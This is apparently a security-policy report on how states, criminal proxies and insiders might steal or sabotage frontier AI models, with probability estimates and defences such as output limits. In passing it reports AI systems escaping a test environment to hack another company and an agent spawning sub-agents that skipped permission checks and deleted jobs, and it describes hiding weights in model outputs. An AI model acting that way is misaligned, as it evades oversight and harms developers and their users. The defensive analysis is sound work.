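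To convict someone of economic espionage, American prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for it. Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai after he had copied most of the files, which suggests that he expected the state to reward his work and was not acting on its instructions. He is therefore a poor example of a proxy, though his case shows how China can benefit from an insider it did not recruit.

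In a smaller incident, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which have people rate and correct models' answers, had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one of these was Mythos Preview, which they could use for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors took no weights or customer data and did not enter the company's core networks.

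Nothing suggests that a state was involved. Still, an outside tip alerted Anthropic, and a contractor working for a foreign service would have had good reason to make sure nobody sent one. The pool of possible recruits is also large. According to ai.rud.is, roughly 50,000 people do this kind of work for Anthropic through outside firms, and only those firms had vetted them. An intelligence service could use such a contractor to test an unreleased model's hacking skills, but not to copy the model.

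ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has also had trouble with an insider. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. The company denied reports that the damage ran to millions of dollars, and there was no sign that a foreign state was involved. But this is one of the few public cases of an insider sabotaging training, which a state might ask someone to do.

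### Suppliers and outside intruders

Three supply-chain attacks show how criminals and state hackers can reach an AI developer without choosing it as a target:

- In November 2025 an intruder at the analytics company Mixpanel copied names, email addresses and approximate locations of people who used OpenAI's models through its developer platform. OpenAI's own systems were untouched, but such a list would help anyone who wanted to send its customers deceptive emails.
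- In March 2026 criminals inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free program that connects other software to AI models. One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for leading AI developers. Meta reportedly paused its work with the company.
- Later that month hackers took over Axios, a free component that very many web applications use to send requests. One of OpenAI's automated systems downloaded the altered version while it had access to the certificate that proves the company's Mac applications are genuine. OpenAI concluded that the hackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

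Google linked the Axios attack to a financially motivated North Korean group, which makes it the clearest known case of state-linked hackers running code inside a frontier developer's systems. It does not count as an attack on an AI developer under this report's definition, because the hackers spread the code to everyone who installed the component and did not go after anything OpenAI held. But if they had noticed they were inside OpenAI's systems, they might have done so, or sold the access to someone more interested in AI.

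The Mercor breach may have mattered more to AI developers than the theft of an ordinary customer list. Instructions for producing training data can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its next model, and they are among the algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe. A criminal who found such documents by chance could offer them to a foreign competitor.

Breaking into a developer deliberately has also become easier. In September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The team said it had reached OpenAI's internal code repository before it reported the flaws to the company, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). On RAND's scale, a team of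 three would rank far below a state operation in people and money. If such a team could reach the code, a contractor like i-Soon probably could too. AI systems can also break into developers without a human intruder. In July 2026 OpenAI's own AI systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026).

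Chinese developers have also been attacked from outside. In January 2025, DeepSeek restricted new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks on its services. Chinese state media reported that the attacks came from American IP addresses, but IP addresses are poor evidence of who was responsible.

### Current security ratings

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates rather than states. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Faisal reports that Reuters could not verify its account. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither had fully reached SL3.

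Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, because an outsider cannot check how strictly a company enforces its own rules. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a capable state could get in, since Anthropic says much the same itself. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it aimed to protect its more capable models against most attackers, but excluded the following:

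- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for instance with new methods of attack or through a compromised insider;
- about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from previously unknown flaws;
- sophisticated insiders, including anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time.

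The August edition kept state attackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, met the standard needed to stop them.

The ten non-state groups are, in effect, the most capable proxies. Anthropic still aims to stop weaker criminals, but a state could hire them and give them an exploit for an unknown flaw, such as those in the Coruna kit. These criminals could then attack in a way that Anthropic does not claim to be able to stop, even though it would have counted them among the attackers it can handle. The number of groups to worry about therefore depends on what states are willing to share.

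Anthropic uses ten main controls against the attackers it considers in scope. It limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so that copying several terabytes takes longer and is easier to spot. A second employee must approve any access to weights, and staff computers run only software approved in advance. The company also rejects sensitive commands from unapproved network locations, which should make a stolen password useless on an attacker's own machine. In the August report, it withheld its caveats about six of the ten controls and did not say which six.

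No public incident is known to have tested these controls. The contractors used a model through an outside platform, and Ding took documents from a different company. The lack of a known theft therefore does not show that the controls work.

One mishap in the August report reveals a gap in Anthropic's monitoring. As ai.rud.is recounts, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring any of these agents and found out about them only because the jobs had disappeared. An intruder who took over an employee's account and used agents to copy files quietly would have left no such clue. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does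 not cover all AI use on sensitive clusters.

Better protection would be expensive and would slow research. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can see. Rosen also wants the US government to give the companies classified assessments of the threat. Anne Neuberger, a former deputly national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do more. A company that moved first would risk falling behind its rivals, which could keep working at full speed while it rebuilt its systems.

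## Estimating how likely each kind of operation is

How much a developer should spend on tighter controls over suppliers, staff and networks depends partly on who is likely to attack it and with whose help. There are too few known cases at AI developers to estimate this by counting them. An analyst can instead start from how often states have used proxies or partners against other targets and correct that figure for errors in the records. The analyst can then adjust it for what an AI developer holds and combine it with the expected number of attempts.

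### Proxies in recorded state operations

The best starting point is HD-CY.CON, a dataset built by political scientists in Heidelberg, because it separates operations that states ran themselves from those they sponsored. Harnisch and Zettl-Schabath (2023), in *Sicherheit durch Verschleierung*, used it to study 1,265 operations from 2000 to 2019.

| Attacker, as the coders classed it | Operations |
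|---|---|
| Hacktivists and patriotic hackers | 465 |
| State-sponsored proxies | 309 |
| Autocratic states acting directly | 123 |
| Democratic states acting directly | 62 |
| Everyone else, including criminals and unknown attackers | 306 |

States were involved in 494 of these operations, and 309 of those (63 per cent) involved a proxy. China sponsored 105 of the proxied operations, Russia 59, Iran 52 and North Korea 33. Democracies sponsored only four, all carried out by DarkHotel, a group that researchers link to South Korea.

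A larger successor, the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), lists 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024 in its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*. According to SWP, 29 per cent of the operations in the repository have a link to a state, compared with 39 per cent (494 of 1,265) in the older dataset.

The 29 per cent figure covers all state-linked operations, whether or not a proxy took part, and it depends on which other incidents the compilers included. A wave of hacktivism would lower it even if states attacked as often as before. The useful figure for this estimate is the share of state-linked operations that involved a proxy.

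### Why 63 per cent is probably too high

The coders relied on what governments and security companies said about each group, and many groups once taken for proxies turned out to be part of the state. Russia was involved in 96 of the operations, and the coders counted 59 of them (61 per cent) as proxied. But four groups carried out 67 of the 96: Fancy Bear (also known as APT28), Cozy Bear, Sandworm and Turla. Western governments now treat all four as parts of the GRU, the SVR or the FSB. If none of the four used outside help, proxies took part in at most 29 of the 96 operations, or 30 per cent.

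The Chinese figures have the same problem, because the dataset lists units of the People's Liberation Army as proxies. Harnisch and Zettl-Schabath linked 56 Chinese operations to a particular part of the state, 20 of them to army units and 36 to groups under the Ministry of State Security. Some of the ministry's groups are private companies, but even if all of them were, companies would account for only 64 per cent of the 56 operations.

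The coding rules also inflate the count. Heidelberg University's *Codebook Heidelberg Cyber Conflict Dataset (HD-CY.CON) 1.0* (2021) allowed coders to record a suspected state role when experts generally saw a group as state-sponsored, even if nobody had said that the particular attack was. A contractor that also carries out attacks on the side would then appear as a proxy in operations its government knew nothing about.

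Other errors make the figure too low. Analysts in 2022 and 2023 took NoName057(16) for ordinary hacktivists. According to *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026), the United States and its partners concluded in December 2025 that a Russian youth-monitoring centre created on the Kremlin's behalf had set up the group. The centre's employees had helped develop the group's attack software, paid for servers and selected targets. Some of the 465 hacktivist operations in the older dataset may have had similar sponsors. Purchased access is even easier to miss, because investigators often never learn that a broker sold it.

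A reasonable estimate is therefore that outsiders do at least some of the work in 25 to 60 per cent of state operations, with 40 per cent as a convenient middle value.

### Operations that never reach the datasets

HD-CY.CON could omit an attack on an AI developer for several reasons. The compilers left out attempts that did no harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, so emails that a company's defences stopped would not count. They also left out incidents in which the victim denied losing data and no third party contradicted the denial. A theft from a private company by an unknown intruder would qualify only if it became a political issue.

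The record also depends heavily on Western security companies. Companies based in democracies attributed 199 of the state-linked operations, while those countries' governments attributed 89. Companies in autocracies attributed 46, and most of those attributions came from Kaspersky and China's Qihoo 360. The dataset therefore probably misses many operations by the United States and its allies.

Harnisch and Zettl-Schabath tested whether language explained the gap. Their team coded Russian and Chinese sources for about 50 incidents from 2013 to 2016 and found hardly any operations that Western reports had missed. The gap must arise earlier, in what victims and companies notice and choose to publish.

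Publicity also distorts the record. *2024 Cyber Activity Balance* (Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp) points out that hacktivists and extortionists advertise their attacks and may exaggerate them. Chinese espionage gets less detailed coverage. For 2022 to 2024, the repository has twice as many China-linked operations against targets in "Europe" as against EU member states, partly because reports often do not name the victims' countries.

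The estimated proxy share may be too low, because states use proxies to avoid attention, or too high, because contractors who attack in bulk get caught more often than careful state officers do. It is hard to know which, and that is a reason to keep the range wide.

### An upper bound for joint operations

Joint operations need a different method, because the public record contains no confirmed case in which any two of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea hacked a target together. The absence of cases still limits how common such operations can be. If a share *q* of operations is joint, the chance of finding none among *N* is (1 − *q*)^*N*. For *N* = 300 and *q* = 1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on *q* is about 1 per cent. In general, the bound is about 3/*N*.

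Three hundred is close to the real number for these four states. HD-CY.CON has 249 operations by their supposed proxies, 37 that Russia ran directly and at least ten that China did directly, which makes at least 296. Adding every direct operation by any autocracy to the 249 gives 372, so *N* is between 296 and 372.

The assumption that none of them was joint is based on the known cases, and an analyst should check it against the data. The codebook allows up to five attacking countries per incident, and EuRepoC puts multiple entries in one cell, separated by semicolons, so an analyst can filter for incidents with two countries. Each result would need checking by hand, because the second country could also reflect a disagreement about who was responsible.

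The bound must also allow for joint operations that nobody recognised as joint. Let *d* be the probability that a joint operation becomes known to be joint, divided by the probability that an ordinary state operation becomes known at all. The bound is then 3/(*dN*). Nobody has measured *d*, so the values here are illustrative.

| Operations counted (*N*) | All recognised (*d* = 1) | Half recognised (*d* = 0.5) | One in ten recognised (*d* = 0.1) |
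|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 700 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 4% |

The last row is a rough estimate for the four states in the larger dataset. It applies the 29 per cent to all 3,416 incidents and assumes that the four states account for about 70 per cent of the resulting number, which is SWP's minimum for their share of state-backed threats to Europe and its partners.

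The first row is there because operations are not independent. Four groups carried out most of Russia's operations, and senior leaders would decide whether to work with another state, in a decision that could cover dozens of operations. Three hundred operations may therefore provide no more information than a hundred independent ones. For the same reason, a new agreement between two governments could make the bound, which reflects past policy, obsolete within months.

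Stuxnet illustrates that *d* can be well below 1. CCDCOE's *Stuxnet (2010)*, an entry in a case collection from a NATO-accredited research centre, still lists the suspected actor as unknown, so a coder who relied on it would record no joint operation. If Stuxnet counts as a joint operation, and is the only one among all 494 state-linked operations, the observed share is 0.2 per cent. The upper bound is then about 1 per cent, because with one case the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7.

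An upper bound is the highest joint share that the record leaves plausible, and the likely share is lower. An analyst who began by treating every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally probable would end with an average of roughly 1/(*dN*). With *N* = 300, that is 0.3 per cent if every joint operation comes to light and 3 per cent if one in ten does. A joint share of 2 per cent assumes that about one in six comes to light.

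### Whether a state would want help against an AI developer

These shares come mostly from attacks on governments, companies and activists. A frontier model is a more valuable target than most of those, so a state might be less willing to involve others in the operation.

Deniability is one reason to use outsiders. SWP notes that investigators now follow Russia's known units so closely that the units risk early discovery, which can force them to redesign plans and slow down. An unfamiliar group is less exposed to this risk. If several groups split the work, discovering one need not expose the rest. Contractors provide labour that an intelligence service may lack, and a criminal may already have a password or foothold that would take officers months to get.

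Against this stands the risk that a proxy keeps the weights and sells them. A simple calculation shows how much it should matter. Suppose a proxy multiplies the chance of getting the weights by *m*, leaks or resells them with probability *l*, and a leak destroys a share *v* of their value to the state. Leaving aside pay and the cost of exposure, the proxy is worth using if

*m* × (1 − *l* × *v*) > 1.

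If the proxy leaks the weights one time in five and a leak halves their value, the proxy needs to improve the chance of success by only 11 per cent. If it leaks them half the time and a leak destroys 80 per cent of their value, it needs to improve the chance by 67 per cent. A broker who only sells access never holds the weights, so *l* is close to zero and almost any improvement is enough. A state is therefore much more likely to buy access from an outsider than to let one carry out the whole theft.

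The value of exclusivity depends on what the state wants. An intelligence service that needs a model for its own surveillance loses little if somebody else has a copy, but a state trying to overtake the leading developers loses much more because a leak also helps its other rivals.

China's record fits the theft of AI secrets best. More than a third of its state operations served economic aims, according to Harnisch and Zettl-Schabath, and the industries its hackers spied on matched the priorities in its five-year plans. In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to spy on each other's companies for commercial gain. Security companies then saw a marked drop in Chinese operations against American targets, but the operations resumed from 2017 through proxies of the Ministry of State Security, often with staff from private technology firms. China was also reorganising its armed forces at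 the time, so the agreement may not have caused the shift to contractors. Diplomatic pressure over AI theft could still increase the use of proxies.

A proxy used for sabotage would have nothing to resell, but a mistake could start a crisis, which gives a state reason to use its own officers. In the dataset, 15 of Russia's 59 proxied operations were disruptive, a category that includes leaks of stolen documents, compared with 3 of China's 105. But the Russian count includes GRU units, so it is weak evidence about real outsiders.

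Sabotage also gives two states a better reason to cooperate than theft does, because one success helps both and leaves them nothing to divide, as with Stuxnet. Joint attempts therefore make up a larger share of sabotage operations than of thefts, although sabotage is probably much rarer.

Criminals rarely need a state's direction to extort companies, so most extortion attempts against AI developers will be ordinary crime, perhaps tolerated by a government. But state hackers can also use a ransom demand to disguise their operation as they leave. Bendiek and colleagues report that only two Chinese state-linked groups and a new ransomware gang, Warlock, exploited two flaws in Microsoft SharePoint before the flaws were disclosed. Analysts suspect that Warlock has ties to the Chinese state.

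### When a state would share stolen weights

Two states can each have a complete copy of a stolen model, so sharing looks cheap. The cost is that a copy in an ally's hands may leak, strengthen a future rival, or reach a user whose conduct tells the developer that its model has gone. A state would be most willing to accept these risks in four situations:

- The ally supplied something essential, such as an insider or a way into the network, and asked for a copy in return.
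- The thief lacks the chips to run the model, and the ally has them.
- A newer model has made the stolen one less valuable.
- The two are fighting a common enemy, and the model would help immediately.

China has the least need to share, because it has strong developers of its own. Russia, North Korea and Iran would gain more from a partner with computing power, but would also risk losing control of what they had stolen. A state with enough chips could avoid most of that risk by running the stolen model itself and answering its ally's questions without handing over the weights.

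If a state steals weights alone and later gives its ally a copy, the theft was not a joint operation. The transfer still matters to the victim because it increases the number of states that can use the model.

### From shares to yearly probabilities

Suppose a developer faces a 50 per cent chance of a serious attempt by a state in a given year. If 40 per cent of such attempts involve a proxy, multiplying gives a 20 per cent chance of an attempt through a proxy. If 2 per cent are joint, the chance of a joint attempt is 1 per cent.

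This multiplication assumes at most one attempt a year. If there are on average *a* independent attempts a year, and a share *r* of them are of the relevant kind, the chance of at least one of that kind in a year is 1 − e^(−*ar*). The table uses this formula.

| Average attempts a year | Chance of any attempt | Chance of a proxied attempt, if the share is 20 / 40 / 60% | Chance of a joint attempt, if the share is 0.5 / 2 / 10% |
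|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 13 / 24 / 34% | 0.3 / 1.4 / 7% |
| 3 | 95% | 45 / 70 / 83% | 1.5 / 6 / 26% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 86 / 98 / 99.8% | 5 / 18 / 63% |

At ten attempts a year, a proxied attempt is likely whichever share is right, so further argument over the dataset's coding would change that estimate little. The joint estimate remains very sensitive to the share. An analyst with limited time should therefore use it to estimate *d* and the number of attempts.

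### Ranges for 2027

The ranges in the next table are this report's own judgement. They cover all frontier developers worldwide combined, so the figures for a single company would be lower. A serious attempt means a deliberate state operation, with at least the resources of RAND's OC3 class, that tries to obtain something a developer holds or damage its work. It counts even if it fails.

The ranges assume 3 to 15 such attempts in the year, which is few compared with the number of operations RAND thinks the most capable states can run in a year. The right-hand column gives the chance that a government or the developer concerned publicly reports or alleges such an operation during 2027, whenever it took place.

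| Kind of operation | Happens in 2027 | Publicly reported in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A state acts alone | 90–99% | 30–55% |
| A proxy does any part of the work | 75–98% | 10–25% |
| An independent criminal attempts the whole theft of weights for a state | 2–8% | Under 1% |
| A group uses tools or relay networks that it shares with others of the same state | 70–95% | 10–25% |
| One group lets another of the same state into a developer's network | 3–12% | 1–3% |
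| Two of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cooperate | 1–8% | Under 1% |
| The United States and an ally cooperate against a Chinese developer | 5–30% | 1–5% |
| Tacit coordination between states or groups | 5–25% | Under 1% |

The estimate for proxies is high mainly because contractors and purchased access are common. It does not mean that a criminal gang will probably steal a frontier model for a government. The relevant figure for that is in the third row.

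The public estimate for proxies is based separately on the record from 2024 to 2026, when no government or developer publicly established a proxied attack of this kind on a frontier developer. Under a standard statistical assumption for rare events (the Jeffreys prior), three years without a case imply about a 13 per cent chance that one will be publicly established in the next year. More scrutiny of the companies' security could raise this chance, but delays in attribution lower it. For example, GRU hackers broke into three Estonian ministries in November 2020, but Estonia did not publicly name the unit responsible until September 2024, according to Bund and colleagues.

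The estimate for the United States and its allies is higher because of their record of joint hacking, but it is the least certain because the datasets contain very little about their current operations. There is also no public evidence of a joint attack on a Chinese AI developer.

The probabilities from RAND's experts concern whether an attack would succeed, so they are no substitute for estimates of who would take part.

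### What should change the estimates

New evidence should move these figures by different amounts:

| Observation | Suggested change |
|---|---|
| Leaked contractor files show that a ministry ordered or priced access to AI developers | Raise the proxy share from 40 to 50–60% |
| Several indictments describe attacks on AI developers by officers working without outsiders | Lower the proxy share to 25–30% |
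| A criminal broker offers access to an AI developer, and a state group later uses it | Raise the estimate for purchased access, but leave the joint estimate alone |
| One adversary's exclusive malware repeatedly installs another's at any victim, and investigators rule out hijacking | Multiply the estimate for adversaries' cooperation by three to five |
| Messages or testimony show that two adversaries' services planned a hack together | Multiply it by five to ten |
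| Two adversaries sign another general agreement on information security | Little or no change |
| Investigators get full access to several serious intrusions by these states and find no partner | Lower it, by more if the investigators could have recognised one |

Evidence should change the estimated probability of cooperation according to how much more often it would appear if the states were cooperating than if they were not. Suppose investigators find malware in a developer's network that hackers from two states have used. If joint operations would leave such an overlap 60 per cent of the time and other operations 30 per cent, the discovery doubles the odds, raising an initial probability of 2 per cent to only about 4 per cent. Malware that one state's hackers had clearly installed for the other state's hackers might be a hundred times as likely if the states were cooperating, which would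 raise the same 2 per cent to 67 per cent.

Counting shared malware as proof of cooperation is therefore a serious error, and several others are common:

- **Merging the categories.** "A 95 per cent chance of joint or proxied attacks" may be correct, but nearly all of it comes from proxies.
- **Using the bound as a forecast.** If one joint operation in ten comes to light, the record cannot exclude a joint share of 10 per cent. That does not make 10 per cent the best estimate.
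- **Counting one finding several times.** When news outlets and think tanks repeat a security company's claim about a shared server, the evidence is still one server.
- **Confusing operations with victims.** Bendiek and colleagues counted fewer operations against EU targets in 2025 than in 2024 (179 against 211), but more affected targets (388 against 357). A developer that relies on the same suppliers as everyone else can face a growing risk while the number of operations falls.

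## Changing the threat model for stolen weights

A threat model sets out who might attack a developer, how, and which of those attacks the developer intends to stop. AI developers usually sort attackers into classes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's safety framework that covered criminal groups but covered state programmes only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". Some other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Sorting by class works badly when a criminal sells access to the developer's systems to an intelligence service, because the developer has promised to stop only the criminal.

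### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights. It divides them into nine groups: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing them, attacks specific to AI, unusual routes into data and networks, physical access, supply chains, and human intelligence. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

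RAND then used interviews and workshops with experts to score how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each vector. Scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20 per cent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 per cent, in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives the scores for seven vectors that a partner could supply.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
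| Finding and using a single unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access to unknown flaws in large numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Tampering with software the developer builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Going through vendors that hold the developer's information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
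| Reaching a network cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

These scores helped RAND decide what each security level requires. A measure against a particular vector belongs to the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. The full table shows nine vectors that score 1 for crime syndicates and insiders but higher for states, although RAND's text counts eight. They include placing a job candidate and picking up the signals that computers give off. A developer that aims for SL3 can therefore leave out defences that only states would test. This gap matters if a state plants an employee and a gang carries out the rest of the attack.

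The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 protection, so a 5 does not mean that an attack would work four times out of five against a frontier developer. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief never gets them. Each score describes whichever member of a class is best at that attack, so a single gang may not have every ability in the OC3 column. The column already looks rather like a partnership between the best criminals and the best-placed insiders.

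The experts' answers also varied widely on supply chains, physical access and human intelligence. Outside help is especially useful in these areas, so the scores that matter most for operations carried out through proxies are among the least certain.

### What RAND covered and what it left out

RAND did consider attackers who get help. It reported that exploits for unknown flaws sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and that a service for defeating common two-step logins cost $400 a month. It also warned that capable attackers can anonymously hire local criminals to break into a building, at almost no risk to themselves. An employee who helps the attackers may never learn who they are working for, because a recruiter can pose as anyone and choose a story that suits the employee's convictions.

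RAND also advises defenders at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities. Because OC3 contains both gangs and insiders, SL3 includes the measures needed against each.

RAND did not score combinations of attack vectors. It said that its assessment of separate vectors did not capture attackers' ability to combine them, and that this ability influenced the security levels only through the experts' general judgement. In their study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also rated each vector separately, though they noted that a real campaign will typically chain several.

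A more basic problem is that RAND defines each class as having all the abilities of the classes below it. This implies that an intelligence service gains nothing from working with a criminal, since it can already do whatever the criminal can. In practice, the criminal may have spent months getting into a network that the service has not yet entered.

RAND acknowledged that it had simplified differences in attackers' funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access into one scale. For proxied operations, a developer should at least record access separately, because it can be transferred in an afternoon, while expertise takes years to build. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) goes further and describes attackers by six attributes. It is meant to help developers judge the risks of releasing a model's weights openly, so they would need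 to adapt it to theft.

### What a partner adds

Suppose stealing weights takes four stages: entering the network, spreading through it, reaching the weights and removing them. Group A, a criminal gang, is very good at getting in. Group B, a team from an intelligence service, gets in less often but is better at the later stages. All figures are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Better of the two |
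|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Spread | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reaching the weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Removal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **All four stages** | **0.7%** | **3%** | **9%** |

Each figure is the chance that a group gets through a stage after reaching it. The calculation assumes that a group's chance at one stage does not depend on how the intruders got through the earlier ones, and that neither group's attempt affects the other's.

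If the groups attack separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0072) × (1 − 0.03), or 3.7 per cent. If they work together and the better group handles each stage, the chance is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 9 per cent. When two groups are good at different things, working together therefore raises the chance of success much more than a second, separate attempt does.

Betrayal can also ruin a joint operation. If the chance of betrayal is 10 per cent, this operation's chance of success falls from 9 to 8.1 per cent. The chance of betrayal would have to reach about 59 per cent before two separate attempts were as likely to succeed as the joint one.

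Now suppose the developer makes removal so difficult that each group has only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at that stage. Group A's overall chance falls to 0.04 per cent and Group B's to 0.06 per cent. Their joint chance is 0.18 per cent, which is still three times Group B's chance alone. But the partnership now adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, instead of six points, because neither group can supply the skill at removal that the other lacks.

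The independence assumption probably overstates a partnership's chance of success. Group B may get in only where security is poor, which may explain its 0.5 at the later stages. If Group A gave it access to a better-protected developer, Group B would do worse than its record suggests. It would also know less about the network than if it had broken in itself, and the handover could alert the defenders.

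The example also does not show how often such partnerships form. Purchased access is probably common, while cooperation between hostile states is probably rare. Since the calculation is the same for both, a developer that prepares for purchased access also gets some protection against cooperating states.

### What to do about footholds and suppliers

A developer should treat a criminal's foothold as possible state access. Its security team should judge an intrusion's severity by what it could lead to, not by how crude the malware looks. Suppose that an ordinary criminal intrusion costs the company $1 million, and that losing its newest weights would cost $1 billion. If the chance that the foothold leads to the theft of those weights is more than one in a thousand, the expected loss from that theft exceeds the ordinary damage.

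In practice this means finding out whether anyone else has used the same way in, replacing every credential the intruder could have copied, and checking the records of access to weights before closing the case. The team may have little time, and could miss the whole theft if it leaves routine malware until the next working day. In its September 2026 report on the misuse of Claude, Anthropic described criminals who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

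Suppliers and contractors belong in the threat model for the same reason. One group in Anthropic's report broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. An AI developer among those customers could have lost data even if its own security was excellent.

RAND requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the developer by SL3, and it allows no outside service to access the weights. A small data-labelling firm will struggle to meet the supplier requirement. If it cannot, the developer can reduce the firm's access.

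Developers would benefit from listing which of the four stages each supplier could provide to an attacker. A recruitment firm might provide entry. A company that manages the developer's computers remotely might also provide a way to spread. A cloud host could conceivably provide all four, so it deserves much closer scrutiny than its reputation alone would suggest.

### Protecting what a partner cannot supply

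Entry is the easiest stage to buy. Suppose ten criminal brokers each have a 20 per cent chance, independently of one another, of holding a working way into a developer. The chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. Making entry harder will still keep out many attackers, but a developer should not count on it to keep out a state that can try many brokers. For planning, it is safer to assume the state's chance of entry is 1. In the example, this raises Group B's overall chance from 3 to 10 per cent.

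An insider can carry out the third stage, reaching the weights. To limit this risk, RAND's SL3 allows at most 20 people to have the ability to copy weights and requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve any full copy. Researchers work through interfaces that let them use a model without reading its weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted only the low tens of people to have access, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

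Removing the weights is the best candidate for a stage that no partner can supply, because someone has to get a very large file out of the developer's systems however many groups take part. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than that, whatever the method. A limit on outgoing data works equally well against a criminal, a spy and an employee, so the developer does not need to know which of them it faces.

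This protection fails if the attacker's partner is an administrator who can raise the limit or a cloud host that can route data around it. RAND therefore calls for hardware to enforce the limit from SL4 onwards. The developer should also make sure that no single employee or supplier can change it.

### How low the limit has to be

For researchers who need to run their own programs on the weights, RAND suggests limiting total output to, for example, less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. At that rate, a complete copy would take more than a century. But thieves can compress weights, and part of a model may be enough, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. Copying a tenth at the maximum rate would still take ten years.

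RAND also gives the example of a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with no more than 50 accounts. If a model takes up 1 terabyte and its useful size is 100 gigabytes, one dishonest employee would need more than eight years to remove those 100 gigabytes, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in two months. Together, the accounts could release 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of the model's full size.

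Individual quotas are therefore a poor defence against attackers who pool what they have. The developer also needs a limit on the total amount that leaves, counted across accounts, offices and suppliers. RAND's 1 per cent is a limit of this kind, and the individual quotas in its example would together exceed it.

Limits on outgoing data are harder to set for servers that answer customers, because those servers have to send the answers out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has taken over such a server and hides the weights in answers to fake customers. Compressing the weights more reduces the number of answers the attacker needs. If a developer set its limit based on the size of the uncompressed file, the theft would take less time than the developer expected.

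Researchers have proposed two ways to protect these servers without cutting off customers:

- *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers. Text generally compresses much better than weights, so the developer could lower the limit and still serve its customers. Its most capable models might send only a few bits to a weaker model, which would write the full answer.
- *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's output for signs that someone is using it to smuggle out weights. The aim is to lengthen the time a secret theft takes from minutes or hours to days or years.

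Some experts told RAND that output limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The experts disagree partly about how much data a developer's staff and customers need, which each developer can measure. Output limits also do nothing to stop distillation, which trains another model on the model's answers.

### Whether strong enough security makes combinations irrelevant

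A developer could object that it needs none of this if it prepares for OC5, the strongest class of attacker. RAND gave OC5 its highest score for bribing staff, placing candidates and tampering with software suppliers, so a gang's foothold would add very little. A developer that could withstand OC5 would not need a separate list of partnerships, and maintaining one might distract its security team.

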